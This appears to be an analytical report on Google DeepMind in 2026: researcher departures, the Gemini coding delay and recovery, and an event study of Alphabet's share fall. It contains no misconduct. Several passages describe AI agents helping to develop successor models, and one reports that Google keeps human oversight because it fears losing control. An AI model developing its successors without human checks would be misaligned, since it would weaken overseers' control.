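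Companies may also consider their rivals' releases when timing their own. In the first three days of September, Anthropic released Fable 5.1, Google released Gemini 3.8 Flash and OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra. In November, GPT-6.2 and Gemini 4 Neon came out a day apart. These could be coincidences, since the labs were releasing so many models that some were bound to come out close together.

The best-known case is GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released 23 days after Gemini 3 Pro and ten days after Altman's "code red" memo. 9to5Mac describes it as a response to Gemini. But Malay Mail's *OpenAI beefs up GPT models in AI race with Google* (2025) reports that Fidji Simo, then in charge of OpenAI's applications, confirmed the alert and denied that it had brought the release forward. Ten days is very little time to build a model, so OpenAI must have done most of the work already. It could still have released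 the model sooner than planned, so the dates are consistent with both accounts.

Expectations of how quickly labs should release models also changed over the year. When OpenAI released Astra in September, Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) said that OpenAI had fallen off the "breakneck pace" of its rivals, although its previous flagship had been generally available for 56 days. In February, Google had regained first place with a Gemini flagship released 93 days after its previous one.

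## Why researchers left

The researchers who joined Google's two main rivals have said the least about their reasons. Noam Shazeer called leaving a "difficult decision" in his farewell post, reproduced in Hindustan Times' *Google spent $2.7 billion to rehire AI legend Noam Shazeer*, but didn't explain it. John Jumper gave no reason in his announcement either. When Love, Mascarenhas and Metz were reporting *Google poised to lose two more senior AI researchers to Anthropic* in June, they asked Shazeer, Jumper, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel for comment, and none of them responded.

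At least seven other former researchers have given reasons under their own names. None of the seven went to OpenAI or Anthropic.

| Researcher | Reason given | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Ioannis Antonoglou | Too little computing power for the training methods he believed in | Co-founded Reflection AI |
| Andrew Dai | No prospect of computing power for his project | Founded Elorian |
| Anna Goldie | Freedom to make decisions without layers of approval | Co-founded Ricursive Intelligence |
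| Jeff Dean | The fun and freedom of a start-up | Co-founded Discovery Loop |
| Alex Turner | Google's agreement with the Pentagon | No job lined up |
| Josh Engels | AI advancing faster than safety research | Joined METR, a nonprofit |
| Bilal Chughtai | AI advancing faster than safety research | Recruiting people to work on preventing an AI catastrophe |

Explanations of the moves to rivals therefore rest mostly on anonymous accounts. Nolan interviewed three current employees and one former employee for the Fortune article of 10 August, and three current and two former employees for the one of 27 August. Nolan doesn't say whether anyone was interviewed for both, so there were between five and nine sources. Most still worked at DeepMind, so they were largely describing their colleagues' motives.

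### Shares in Anthropic and OpenAI

One employee told Nolan that there was "a lot of just hopping over to pre-IPO labs". Engineers were hurrying to join Anthropic and OpenAI before the companies went public, hoping their shares would make them very rich. Love and colleagues also reported that the upcoming listings offered a rare payday even to people who were already well paid.

Joining Anthropic offered a real financial opportunity, though a smaller one than its early employees had. The company had recently raised money at a valuation of $965 billion, according to Outlook Business' *Google Set to Lose Two More Researchers to Anthropic*. Shares granted at that valuation would double only if the company reached a valuation of $1.93 trillion. For someone joining in the summer of 2026, the size of the grant probably mattered more than any jump in the share price at the listing.

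Kahn reported that Google had given some DeepMind researchers stock options that vest, or become theirs to keep, on an accelerated schedule, which it started doing to stop Meta from luring people away with enormous pay packages. An engineer also told Nolan that some staff received large retention and equity bonuses. Faster vesting has a drawback, because researchers have less to lose by leaving once the options are theirs.

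Kahn nevertheless thought money was unlikely to have motivated Shazeer and Jumper. Shazeer had probably made hundreds of millions of dollars from the Character.AI deal, so another fortune would change his life much less than an ordinary engineer's. Kahn based his view of Jumper on a judgement of Jumper's character.

The employees' accounts are consistent with this, since they were about engineers in general, most of whom have never sold a company. Equity could easily explain many of those engineers' moves without explaining Shazeer's. But it can't explain why 21% of leavers went to Meta, which has been public since 2012. The cash-heavy offers that Nolan's sources also described explain those moves better.

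A Google spokesperson told Nolan that people in technology regularly change companies, and that Google wanted to attract people who shared DeepMind's mission. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) reported that enormous pay and prestigious titles often failed to keep researchers at other labs too.

### Computing power

The best first-hand evidence is about computing power. Google's researchers share the company's own AI chips with its products and cloud customers, and Sundar Pichai said in the spring that the company was "compute constrained". In May, Bloomberg interviewed four former Google researchers about this for a story that The Star published as *Google's own AI researchers jockey for access to its computing* (2026).

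In the summer of 2025, Andrew Dai photographed a board game and asked Gemini who was winning, but it couldn't tell. Dai wanted to build a model that understood images better. He left Google after concluding that he would never get enough computing power to do so there.

Researchers at Google Brain used to receive credits to spend on chips in an internal market. Colleagues could pool their credits, or borrow those of someone on holiday, to start a project. By 2026, according to Dai, people who wanted more computing power often chose short-term questions that might improve the next version of Gemini. Researchers could also lose computing power they had been promised. In 2024 Google paused some research projects for about three months because of a large training run, and some people abandoned their work.

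Antonoglou thought Google was devoting too little computing power to Gemini's post-training, the stage in which developers refine a model after its initial training. He and his co-founder believed reinforcement learning would be the next big advance, but in 2024 they weren't sure Google agreed.

When Anna Goldie was about to leave, Google offered her more computing power to stay. She turned it down and later found about the same amount outside the company. She put more weight on not having to "ask like 10 layers above me for permission" than on how much computing power she had.

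These accounts are specific and on the record, but they come from people who now run or work for start-ups and have an interest in making start-ups sound attractive to researchers. They also all left before the summer of 2026. Google told Bloomberg that it had a "rigorous, ongoing process" for directing computing power to its most important priorities, including long-term research. Pichai has said that DeepMind's work on leading models gets what it needs, which is consistent with what Dai said about DeepMind's other work.

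Shazeer worked on Gemini but still seems to have lost computing power. Two people familiar with the matter told Love and colleagues that, shortly before he announced his departure, Google moved the computing power for one of his projects to a DeepMind team in London. The move was meant to improve collaboration and streamline pre-training. When Love discussed the details on Bloomberg television, she said "we're still piecing it together".

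Mint's *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley*, published later, in October, supports the story. It says that Shazeer sent one of his teams a note saying Google had cut the team's allocation in favour of another project. He left soon afterwards. The note is the closest thing to an explanation from Shazeer himself, though it doesn't give his reason for resigning.

Shazeer had also been working on a new model architecture, still based on the transformer, and one of Bloomberg's sources said it was producing promising results. OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, said Shazeer would lead the company's research on AI architecture, according to Hindustan Times' *Star Google researcher joins OpenAI in coup for ChatGPT creator*. If the architecture project was the one that lost computing power, that could explain why he took the same kind of work elsewhere, but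 Love and colleagues don't say that it was. It is also possible that Google moved the computing power because Shazeer was already leaving.

### Layers of approval

Goldie's remark about ten layers fits the complaints about bureaucracy and caution that Kahn heard from employees. In August, Pichai told staff "We have to accelerate all this work", according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026).

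Bureaucracy alone doesn't explain the timing well, because Shazeer may have made the same complaint in 2021. Bureaucracy probably became a stronger reason to leave as the alternatives improved. In 2026, a researcher tired of approvals could raise hundreds of millions of dollars, as Goldie's company did, and buy computing power directly.

Jeff Dean's departure is the clearest example of someone choosing independence over staying at Google. Pichai tried in several meetings to persuade Dean and his co-founders to stay, according to a Wired report quoted in *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Alex Turner's essay on his own resignation. They decided they would rather have the fun and freedom of a start-up.

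Friends also influence researchers' decisions to leave. Oriol Vinyals wrote in his farewell post that Dean, the person who had brought him to Google, was now "challenging me to take the next leap", The Next Web reported. Tom Hurd of Zeki Data told Nolan that unusually many research-minded people were setting up companies and taking some of their friends with them. Adler and Pritzel had worked with Jumper on AlphaFold before all three chose Anthropic. One senior resignation can therefore lead to several more, even if the others had no particular grievance.

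### Less open-ended science

Many of DeepMind's longer-serving employees joined to do research with no product in mind. "Anyone who joined before 2023 thought they were joining an AI research lab," a former engineer told Nolan, adding that they were later asked to build products for Google. Tom McGrath, who left in 2023, told Bloomberg that some researchers worked on language models because that brought promotion and computing power, even if they were more interested in other work.

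Scientific American's *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here's why scientists aren't alarmed* gives a less gloomy explanation for the end of the team, which otherwise looks like strong evidence of this change. AlphaFold had largely solved the problem that DeepMind set for it. "Why would you carry on if you were already done?" asked Debora Marks, a computational biologist at Harvard Medical School. A DeepMind spokesperson said that many of the team's moves had happened more than a year earlier.

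The AlphaFold researchers went to Anthropic, an odd choice for someone who only wants to do pure science. It is a language-model company with products to sell and a stock market listing to prepare for. Kahn's guess that Jumper saw a better scientific opportunity there is still plausible, because Jumper had become interested in using language models as tools for science. If Kahn is right, Jumper may have objected more to what Google was doing with language models than to working on them.

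DeepMind also made it harder for researchers to publish. According to Nolan, the Financial Times reported in April 2025 that the lab had introduced a tougher internal review and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI. Researchers found it particularly hard to publish work that might expose weaknesses in Google's products or help competitors. DeepMind said it remained committed to publishing and that the new policies would let its teams keep contributing to the wider field.

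Researchers care about publishing because papers show people outside the company what they have done. Hurd noted that DeepMind's hiring figures worsened as its publishing rules tightened, and Zeki's researchers think the rules may have weakened the lab's appeal. But the arrivals-to-departures ratio was falling from a peak in 2023, and over the same years Anthropic grew rapidly and Meta began making very large offers. None of the seven researchers in the table gave the rules as a reason for leaving. OpenAI and Anthropic also keep much of how they train their best models secret, so someone who wanted to publish freely would gain little by moving there.

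### Long hours and the pull of California

One engineer told Nolan about working 60-hour weeks "for quite a long time" and said people burn out when every week is crunch time. All four of Nolan's sources for that article said having to catch up twice in less than five years had hurt morale. Google replied that AI was intensely competitive and pointed to researchers who had publicly said they were excited about their work.

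Some of the frustration was with Demis Hassabis. The former employee called him "known but not seen", and an engineer contrasted him with Google's co-founder Sergey Brin, who had come out of retirement to work closely with the Gemini teams. Google said Hassabis was often in the London office and regularly visited Mountain View. The criticism comes from so few sources that it could easily be the view of only one part of the lab.

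Staff in London also felt what one called a "background pressure" of work moving to Mountain View. An engineer said that Google had been moving reporting lines away from Hassabis for some time before he stepped down as chief executive in August. Constantin (2026), in *Google moved its AI power to California. Kavukcuoglu now holds it*, treated the change as a transfer of leadership from London to California. Some employees told Axios that the change reduced the lab's independence, because Hassabis had been a chief executive and Koray Kavukcuoglu was only a senior vice president. Google disputes that power was moving, and told Nolan that Hassabis and much of the leadership would stay in London and that the lab would keep its research autonomy.

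Nolan mentions the departures of Jumper, Adler and Pritzel alongside this pressure, but quotes none of them about it. All three were leaving well before the August announcement, so any reaction could only have been to the earlier, slower changes. Dean left even though he worked in Mountain View. In June, Google reassigned Shazeer's computing power to London.

### The Pentagon agreement

In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon signed similar agreements. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and the Pentagon responded by labelling it a supply-chain risk.

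In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Turner (2026) describes spending months trying to stop Google from signing. He thought Google wouldn't mind losing a hundred ordinary engineers but might listen to one person it couldn't replace. He chose Dean, who had signed a pledge in 2018 not to support lethal autonomous weapons. Turner also thought a larger group would be easier to break up, because Google could offer some members retention bonuses.

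Dean signed a legal brief supporting Anthropic, but Turner saw no sign that Dean had threatened to resign. Turner wrote a 25-page proposal for contract terms and independent oversight. Hassabis referred him to two senior policy staff, who never evaluated the proposal as far as Turner knows. After Google signed, Turner posted on X that the company had accepted that it could not veto how the government used its models (Fortune, 2026).

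Turner writes that he would probably have stayed a few more months without the deal. He began thinking about leaving in February, when he realised Google was likely to sign it. He had also wondered whether he could do better safety work elsewhere. He turned down an approach from OpenAI's safety team and was unemployed when he published the essay.

According to Turner, Hassabis told staff that Google's AI principles had not changed and that the company needed to work with governments. Turner replies that Google had removed its bans on weapons and surveillance from those principles in February 2025. IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* reports that Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind engineer in Britain, said the company had responded to staff by encouraging them to trust its leaders.

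Very few people seem to have resigned over the deal. Axios wrote that "multiple employees" had publicly said they did, but the only one Turner knew of besides himself was René Mayrhofer, a director of security for Android who did not work at DeepMind. Business Today (2026) reports that Mayrhofer's farewell note also criticised Google for giving up its goal of becoming carbon-neutral. Others may have left over the deal without saying so. Turner later praised Dean for honouring his pledge by leaving, but acknowledged that no public information connects Dean's decision with the Pentagon.

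Far more people objected but stayed. More than 580 Google employees signed a letter asking Pichai to reconsider. Andreas Kirsch, a DeepMind research scientist, said publicly that he felt "incredibly ashamed" of the lab. He was still working there when Turner's essay came out.

In May, a group of London staff began the first formal attempt to unionise a leading AI lab. Google declined to recognise the union voluntarily and offered talks through ACAS, Britain's conciliation service. The two sides then disagreed about which employees the union should represent. The drive shows how unhappy some staff were, but they were trying to change the lab from inside, and if they succeed, some of them could have a reason to stay.

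### How non-compete clauses delay a move

A non-compete clause stops a former employee from working for a competitor for a fixed period. British courts can enforce one if they consider it reasonable, while California law makes nearly all of them void, so a researcher in Mountain View can resign and soon start at OpenAI. DeepMind has made some researchers in London wait six to 12 months on full salary before joining a competitor.

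Jumper announced his move in June, but Outlook Business reported that these restrictions would probably keep him from starting at Anthropic until 2027. By then, much of what he knew about Gemini's coding work will be out of date, since Google has already moved on to Gemini 4. That alone may make it worthwhile for Google to pay someone not to work, even if they still join a competitor.

The wait also weakens the case that Jumper moved for pre-IPO shares. Anthropic was considering a listing as early as the autumn, so any shares it granted on his first day would probably have come after the listing. Anthropic may have promised him shares when he signed, but the terms of his contract are not public.

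### Who goes to a rival and who doesn't

Pre-IPO equity is a reason to choose Anthropic or OpenAI in particular, but only until each company lists. If it was the main attraction, fewer people should leave DeepMind for each company after its listing. Frustration at being behind is also a reason to join those two labs, since an engineer who wants to work on the best model has to join the lab that builds it. That motive should have weakened in the autumn, when Google returned to the top of the rankings. The departure figures for 2027 may help to distinguish the two motives.

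Researchers who leave because they lack computing power may either found a start-up or join a rival. Dai wanted to work on something that Google considered a low priority, and the other big labs were following much the same strategy, so founding a company made sense. Shazeer worked on the design of large language models, and OpenAI wants that work as much as Google does and can test it at full scale. Researchers who leave because of bureaucracy are more likely to found a company, because someone who dislikes asking for permission gains less by joining another large one.

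Researchers who object to military work would rule out OpenAI, which signed a similar agreement, but might find Anthropic more attractive. Such objections may explain some of Anthropic's lead over OpenAI as a destination, but not much, because DeepMind's engineers were already moving to Anthropic in large numbers in 2025, a year before the agreement.

Worries about safety led Engels to a nonprofit and Chughtai to recruiting others, while Turner left with nothing lined up. People who leave because of burnout would probably quit the AI race altogether, or at least take a long break, but their departures are unlikely to make the news. Zeki found that 40% of the people who left DeepMind in the year to August went somewhere other than Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI, and some of them may have left because of burnout.

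## Why the flagship model stalled and how Google caught up

Google's engineers and Koray Kavukcuoglu, who has run Google DeepMind since August, broadly agree that Gemini fell behind in 2026 because Google had been slow to train it for programming and other long tasks. There is less agreement about why Google took so long to fix this, or how it then caught up in a few months.

### Coding came late

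Three of the engineers who spoke to Nolan blamed the delays to Gemini 3.5 Pro on Google's failure to prioritize coding. One dated the mistake to the summer of 2025, saying Google was then preoccupied with protecting its search traffic and beating OpenAI at chat while its rivals were getting ahead on coding and agentic tasks. A Google spokesperson acknowledged that the company needed to improve at both.

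Kavukcuoglu has said something similar on the record, in an interview that Google published and Search Engine Journal quotes in *Google DeepMind Says Gemini Is Evolving From Chatbot To AI Agent*. He said Google learned a lot after Gemini 3 about the difference between coding and software engineering. A model can answer a programming question by writing one piece of code, but to do an engineer's job it has to find the right files in a large project, change them, run the tests, read the errors and try again, perhaps for hours. Kavukcuoglu said Google had been "sort of walking around" this problem before tackling it directly.

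The neglect had already begun when Gemini 3 Pro reached first place on the Intelligence Index in November 2025, but the index gave less weight to long tasks then, so a model could lead it without being especially good at them. The weakness also mattered more as coding tools turned into products for the general public. Anthropic's Cowork, for example, uses the same technology as its programming tool, Claude Code, to organise files and draft documents for people who don't write code.

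Bloomberg's report on the delay in July, which drew on ten current and former employees, suggests some people at Google saw the problem early. 杨 writes in *谷歌大跌5%！报道：Gemini旗舰模型发布延期，编程能力提升不及预期*, a Chinese summary of that report, that Sergey Brin and others pushed for faster work on coding, but rivalry between internal factions held them back. Google Cloud, DeepMind and the Android team were each developing their own AI coding tools.

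At first, Google also restricted how its staff could use Gemini to write or analyse code, because it worried that its private code would leak into training data. It later relaxed the rule, but by then it had missed months when thousands of its programmers could have been finding Gemini's faults. Some engineers didn't want AI writing code at all. Others wanted to use it but had to compete for computing power, according to Android Authority's *Google's next flagship Gemini model reportedly stuck months behind schedule* (2026).

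Reuters spoke to seven people familiar with Gemini's development for a story that The Indian Express published as *Google's DeepMind shakeup reflects drive to make Gemini an AI leader*. Two said that limited computing power and disagreements among Gemini's many project leaders had left coding short of resources. Four blamed bureaucracy for Google's slower releases.

Bureaucracy plausibly explains why Google was slow to respond once its rivals had found something important. One engineer told Nolan that by the time a company notices a mistake like this, months have passed, and then "it also becomes political". But bureaucracy can't be the whole explanation for the stall, because Google was presumably just as bureaucratic when Gemini 3 took the lead.

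In *The Actual Reason Why Google “Fell Out” of the AI Race*, Alberto argues instead that Google withdrew on purpose. He suggests that Demis Hassabis doubted that coding agents were the way to reach AGI and steered the lab towards world models, which simulate how the real world behaves. Alberto calls this informed speculation. The theory fits Hassabis's interests, but two of Reuters' sources said that he had handed Gemini to his deputies to manage soon after getting it started in 2023. Google was also putting more people and computing power into coding from the start of 2026, which is hard to reconcile with a decision to withdraw.

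### The flagship that Google never released

Many people expected Google to unveil Gemini 3.5 Pro at its conference in May, but Google only promised it for June. Android Authority reported that Google changed the model's training data near the end of June to improve its coding, and that the results were disappointing. Google missed the June date and then another in mid-July.

Shao relays a Wall Street Journal account that the candidates Google discarded had improved too little on Flash. That doesn't mean they were bad. A larger model costs more to run, so customers need a good reason to choose it over a smaller one. Flash was getting better every few weeks, which raised the standard the flagship had to meet.

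Flash improved faster partly because it was cheaper to experiment on. A common rule of thumb for the computation needed to train a language model is:

training computation ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

Here *N* is the number of parameters (adjustable numbers) the model uses for each token, and *D* is the number of tokens it trains on. If a Pro model uses five times as many parameters per token as a Flash model, one experiment on Pro takes as much compute as five on Flash with the same data. Google doesn't publish its models' sizes, so the real ratio may be quite different.

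The saving also matters in reinforcement learning, where the model has to attempt each task many times. A coding task may take hundreds of steps, and a smaller model costs less to run at each step. It also costs less to test once it is finished.

Several teams experimenting at once are much more likely to find a useful improvement than one team running a single experiment. If each experiment has an independent 20% chance of succeeding, five teams running one each have a 67% chance that at least one succeeds (1 − 0.8⁵). But an improvement found on a small model may not work as well on a large one.

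Google also had a commercial reason to concentrate on Flash, since demand from developers was growing and chips were scarce. On 21 July, Google still said that Gemini 3.5 Pro would be broadly available once it was ready, according to Axios' *Google releases series of new cheaper Gemini models* (2026), but it also said that day that Gemini 4 was in pre-training. Gemini 4 would soon have replaced a very late Gemini 3.5 Pro, which may be why Google gave up on 3.5 Pro.

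### The coding strike team

Google was already trying to catch up before any of this became public. The Journal reported that it had been moving researchers and computing power to coding since the beginning of the year. By April it had assembled what The Information called a coding strike team, with Brin and Kavukcuoglu directly involved. In a memo, Brin urged staff to close the gap in agents' ability to carry out work and to make Google's models "primary developers" of code. He told them better coding was a step towards AI that could improve itself.

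Brin also spoke to hundreds of employees at a meeting in April, as Anthropic was previewing Mythos, and urged DeepMind to move faster. He no longer holds an executive title at Google, but Reuters reported that he had used his standing as co-founder to get resources for work he considered important, including recursive self-improvement.

Bloomberg separately described a new DeepMind coding team under research engineer Sebastian Borgeaud. This may be the same team or part of it. According to 杨, Kavukcuoglu was meanwhile working with Google's main engineering group to bring together the company's competing internal coding tools.

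John Jumper joined this coding team before he left for Anthropic, according to Turing Post, an AI newsletter. It presents his transfer to the team as conscription, but Jumper hasn't said publicly how he felt about it. Google's coding models improved a good deal after he left, so his departure evidently didn't stop the team's work.

The effort took most of the year to produce results. Gemini 3.5 Flash, released in May, was much better at agentic work than earlier Gemini models, but the new training data failed in June, which showed that Google still hadn't solved the problem in its larger model. Kavukcuoglu said that once Google had learned how to train an agent that could really work on code, "the steps have started becoming faster".

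### The change of leadership

On 5 August, Hassabis handed the running of Google DeepMind to Kavukcuoglu, who reports directly to Sundar Pichai. Hassabis became chair of the lab and chief scientist of Alphabet, and told staff he wanted time to think about "the big picture". In their messages to staff, neither Pichai nor Hassabis connected the change with the delayed model, though Pichai wrote that Google was "super focused on the areas where we need to improve". Google told Axios that Jeff Dean's departure, announced the same day, was unrelated.

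One of Nolan's engineers suspected that the delay had at least sped up the change. When something at Google is doing badly, the engineer said, the company usually responds with a huge reorganisation that shifts computing power and priorities.

The main argument for the change was that one person could now settle disputes. Reuters reported that Kavukcuoglu would have the final say on major decisions at DeepMind, and that senior people in Google's cloud business expected his appointment to ease their disputes with the lab over chips. A source told Axios that he was good at handling Google's internal politics.

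Critics feared that the change would drive away more people and narrow the lab's research. Peter J. Liu, a former Google employee, wrote on X that "more talent will be leaving". Some of the teams under the departing leaders had been unusually free to do research unrelated to training Gemini, and Google did not immediately tell them what would happen to their projects. Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu also announced that several nontechnical teams would move from DeepMind into Google's corporate structure.

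The change was smaller for Gemini than it looked. Five of Reuters' sources said Kavukcuoglu had taken over supervising model development more than a year earlier, so anyone who credits him with the recovery should also give him some of the blame for the lag.

### SemiAnalysis's forecast

Two days after the announcement, Kan, Brookhart and colleagues (2026) of the research firm SemiAnalysis wrote in *Gemini is Cooked but GCP is Cooking* that DeepMind was no longer a frontier lab and that its odds of having the best model again had "dropped to zero". They thought DeepMind's decline would benefit GCP, Google's cloud business.

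They gave several reasons. Many people had left Gemini's reinforcement learning teams. According to industry rumour, Gemini 3.5 Pro was only about as good as Claude Opus 4.5, from the previous November. Google lacked the "religious conviction" needed to build self-improving AI, and it was selling computing power to its competitors under long contracts. They estimated that more than 20% of the AI chips Google would ship between the third quarter of 2026 and the end of 2027 would go directly to Anthropic.

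Kan and colleagues thought the root of the problem was a bureaucratic, slow and timid culture, not the loss of famous researchers. They wrote that the issue was never Dean or Noam Shazeer. They considered the best case for Google, that a new team starting afresh might have a better chance, but rejected it because they expected the culture to stay the same.

Eighty-two days later, Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on the Intelligence Index. The forecast was wrong, at least by that measure, although Google held the lead for only about two weeks. In a note to clients on 9 July, the firm had predicted that Meta and SpaceXAI would probably pass Google by the end of the year. Both did so within about a week, but they fell behind Google again in October.

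Some of the evidence was too weak to support the conclusion. Kan and colleagues pointed out that growth in developers' use of Gemini had slowed from 60% in the first quarter to 38% in the second. But usage rose by six billion tokens a minute in both quarters, from 10 billion to 16 billion and then to 22 billion.

The chip sales are a more serious concern, but most of them had not yet happened when Gemini 3.5 Pro ran into trouble, so they can't explain its delay. The chips Google was already renting to Anthropic might have contributed. Pichai later said, in an interview summarised in Big Technology's *Far from RSI?*, that Google's cloud business was giving up short-term revenue to leave enough computing power for frontier AI. Both accounts could be true, since Google can sell many chips and still turn other customers away.

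The Next Web's *A DeepMind exec finally said what the trillion-dollar AI spend is for* reports that Jasjeet Sekhon, DeepMind's chief strategy officer, described the industry's trillion-dollar spending on AI as a bet on recursive self-improvement. Such statements are easy to make, but together with Brin's memo, they make it hard to argue that nobody senior at Google believed in recursive self-improvement.

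In August, *How cooked is Gemini?*, a post on the personal blog Birchtree, called the verdict overdramatic and pointed out that opinion about who was winning had already changed often. It added that "Google could come out with something extremely impressive any day now."

### Kavukcuoglu's account of the recovery

At the end of November, Kavukcuoglu told the Financial Times that recursive self-improvement had contributed to the jump in Gemini 4's abilities and the faster pace of releases. Xataka, a Spanish technology site, reports that he also credited investments and bets DeepMind had made six or seven months earlier, and said they had paid off gradually, with no great sudden change. According to Mint, he said in the same interview that Brin's involvement had given the work more focus.

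Google's "self-improvement" seems to mean models helping researchers develop new models, rather than a model rewriting itself. Logan Kilpatrick of DeepMind said in September that models help researchers write code, design experiments, test systems and evaluate the results, according to Playtech's *Google DeepMind spune că AI începe să accelereze dezvoltarea altor AI*. If the help is good enough, the researchers finish a better model sooner, and that model can then help more with the next one. Pichai described agents working alongside researchers in various parts of model development, and said the industry was still "pretty far from the end state".

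Google has published one measured example from AlphaEvolve, a Gemini-based agent that searches for better algorithms. The agent sped up one part of the software for training Gemini by 23%, which shortened the whole training process by about 1% because that part accounted for only about a twentieth of the training time. After ten such savings in a row, training would still take more than 90% as long as before.

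In September, Google said that long-running loops of AI agents had "further accelerated" work on Gemini 3.8 Flash by repeatedly evaluating and refining the underlying models. Shao points out that Google's earlier examples of such loops were more limited. In May, two agents built and played a game, and in August, three agents helped train a robotics model.

Google hasn't disclosed how much these loops improved Gemini 4 or sped up its release. unwire.hk's *AI 自我改進帶動 Gemini 能力躍升 Google DeepMind 主管稱仍須保留人類監督* (2026) notes that the interview didn't give the size of the improvement or describe the full training process, and that it doesn't mean Gemini can develop its successor alone. Outsiders can't tell what the agents changed, how many of their suggestions worked, or how often a person had to step in. Mathur's *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* (2026) reports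 that Google intends to keep human oversight of the process because it worries about losing control.

Other factors probably explain some of the faster pace. Google was releasing Flash models, which take few resources to change, and it had been putting more resources into coding for months. Kavukcuoglu said that many of the ideas in Gemini 3.6 and 3.7 Flash went back a year or more. To isolate the effect of the loops, Google would have to report something like how long researchers take to complete the same work with and without them. Kavukcuoglu's account is probably broadly true, but he has a lot to gain from a story about accelerating progress.

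### What the timing shows

The order of events rules out some explanations for Google's decline and recovery, though not all of them.

| When | Google's models | Google's people |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | Coding gets too little priority, by one engineer's account | |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro takes first place | |
| By April 2026 | The coding strike team is at work | Brin urges staff to move faster |
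| Early June | Google's best model is fourth on the Intelligence Index | |
| 17–19 June | | Shazeer and Jumper announce that they are leaving |
| Late June | New training data fails to fix Gemini 3.5 Pro's coding | |
| 21 July | Google says Gemini 4 is in pre-training | |
| 5 August | | Dean, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le leave; Kavukcuoglu takes over |
| 28 October | Gemini 4 Carbon takes first place | |

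The departures of Shazeer and Jumper came too late to explain Gemini's poor ranking in June, because Google had been trying to catch up since at least April. Losing them could have made the following weeks harder, especially because Shazeer was one of Gemini's leaders, but insiders blamed the failed June fix on problems with coding and coordination.

The earlier departures of less famous people may have done more damage. If SemiAnalysis is right about the reinforcement learning teams, Google lost some of the specialists it most needed for training agents. The firm says it warned clients about this months before August. But it does not say how many people left or when, so it is impossible to check whether they left before or after the lag.

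It is easier to show that the lag contributed to departures. Bloomberg's sources, like Nolan's, said frustration at being behind led to resignations, with Anthropic among the main destinations. In July, Axios reported that low morale was also partly responsible for Google's slump, so the lag and low morale could worsen each other.

Some of the connection between the researchers' departures and the lab's lost lead may also come from problems that caused both. A shortage of computing power left coding short of resources and gave researchers a reason to leave. Bureaucracy slowed Google's releases and annoyed people who wanted to work faster.

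Google recovered after all the famous departures, so it clearly could finish and release a leading model without those people, though they may have helped build it. Shazeer, Jumper, Dean and Vinyals were all still at Google in late April or May, six or seven months before Kavukcuoglu's interview. Gemini 4 was in pre-training by 21 July, two weeks before Dean and Vinyals left, so Google had probably made many of the model's basic design decisions while they were still there.

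Shazeer's contribution is the hardest to assess. He was working on a new model architecture before he left Google, and Kavukcuoglu has mentioned "new architectural improvements" in recent Gemini models without saying what they are. These improvements may be unrelated to Shazeer's work.

The people who stayed deserve most of the credit for the later stages, including the quick improvement from Argon to Carbon. But that doesn't show whether they can plan a new generation of models equally well. A model that Google began designing after August 2026 would be a better test.

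## What losing leading researchers costs

Investors gave the first estimate of what Google lost when Noam Shazeer and John Jumper resigned. On 22 June 2026, Alphabet's shares fell by as much as 7% and closed down 4.99%. The Indian Express puts the lost market value at about $225 billion and, citing MarketWatch, calls it the company's largest reported one-day loss. The Motley Fool's *Is AI Genius John Jumper Worth $250 Billion?* (2026) reports a loss of about $250 billion over a few days, and Outlook Business's *Alphabet Loses $270 Bn After Google AI Departures* puts it at $270 billion.

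The lowest figure fits the closing price best. Alphabet had about 12.2 billion shares, and ValueRay's *(GOOGL) Alphabet* (2026) gives their last price before the fall as $368.03. A 4.99% fall from that price is $18.36 a share, or $224 billion in total. A loss of $270 billion would need a 6% fall. The shares fell further than that during the day but partly recovered by the close. Outlook Business also dates the fall to Friday 19 June, when US exchanges were closed for Juneteenth.

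### Taking out the market's part of the fall

A share can fall because the whole market is falling. Economists allow for this with an event study, which compares a share's return on the day of some news with the return it would normally have had. MacKinlay (1997), in *Event Studies in Economics and Finance*, sets out the method. The usual calculation is:

abnormal return = *R* − (*α* + *β* × *R*ₘ)

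Here *R* is the share's return that day and *R*ₘ is the return of a broad market index. *β*, or beta, is how far the share usually moves when the index moves by 1%, and *α* is the share's average return on a day when the index doesn't move. Researchers estimate *α* and *β* from a period before the event.

Google's stock page gave Alphabet's beta as 1.23 in July. *α* is tiny over a single day, so leaving it out hardly changes the result. The abnormal loss then depends on how far the index fell on 22 June:

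| Index's return | Alphabet's expected return | Abnormal return | Abnormal loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | −5.0% | $224 billion |
| −0.5% | −0.6% | −4.4% | $196 billion |
| −1% | −1.2% | −3.8% | $169 billion |
| −2% | −2.5% | −2.5% | $114 billion |

The index would have had to fall by about 4% to explain Alphabet's whole drop. If it fell by 2% or less, at least half of the loss was specific to Alphabet.

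That doesn't mean the departures caused it. *Event Studies*, a chapter of an online textbook, warns that an abnormal return only describes how far a price differed from its benchmark. Calling it an effect of the event requires further assumptions, including that nothing else happened to the company that day, which is doubtful here. RTTNews reports that Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, also weighed on the shares by saying that AI was becoming more of a commodity. This was awkward for Alphabet, which was spending heavily on AI and had raised about $141 billion in debt and equity since October.

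SpaceX, in which Alphabet held a stake of nearly 5%, also fell by about 10%, but that probably mattered less. Even if SpaceX was worth $2 trillion, the fall would have cost Alphabet only about $10 billion.

V-Lab's *Alphabet Inc GARCH Volatility Analysis* (2026) forecast annual volatility of 30.79% for Alphabet's shares on 10 June. Dividing by the square root of 252, the number of trading days in a year, gives a typical daily move of 1.9%. Monday's fall was about 2.6 times that. If share returns followed a bell curve, a fall this large would happen about once in 200 trading days, and real shares have large falls more often than the curve predicts. Monday's fall was therefore very large for Alphabet, but shares this volatile can be expected to have one like it every year or so.

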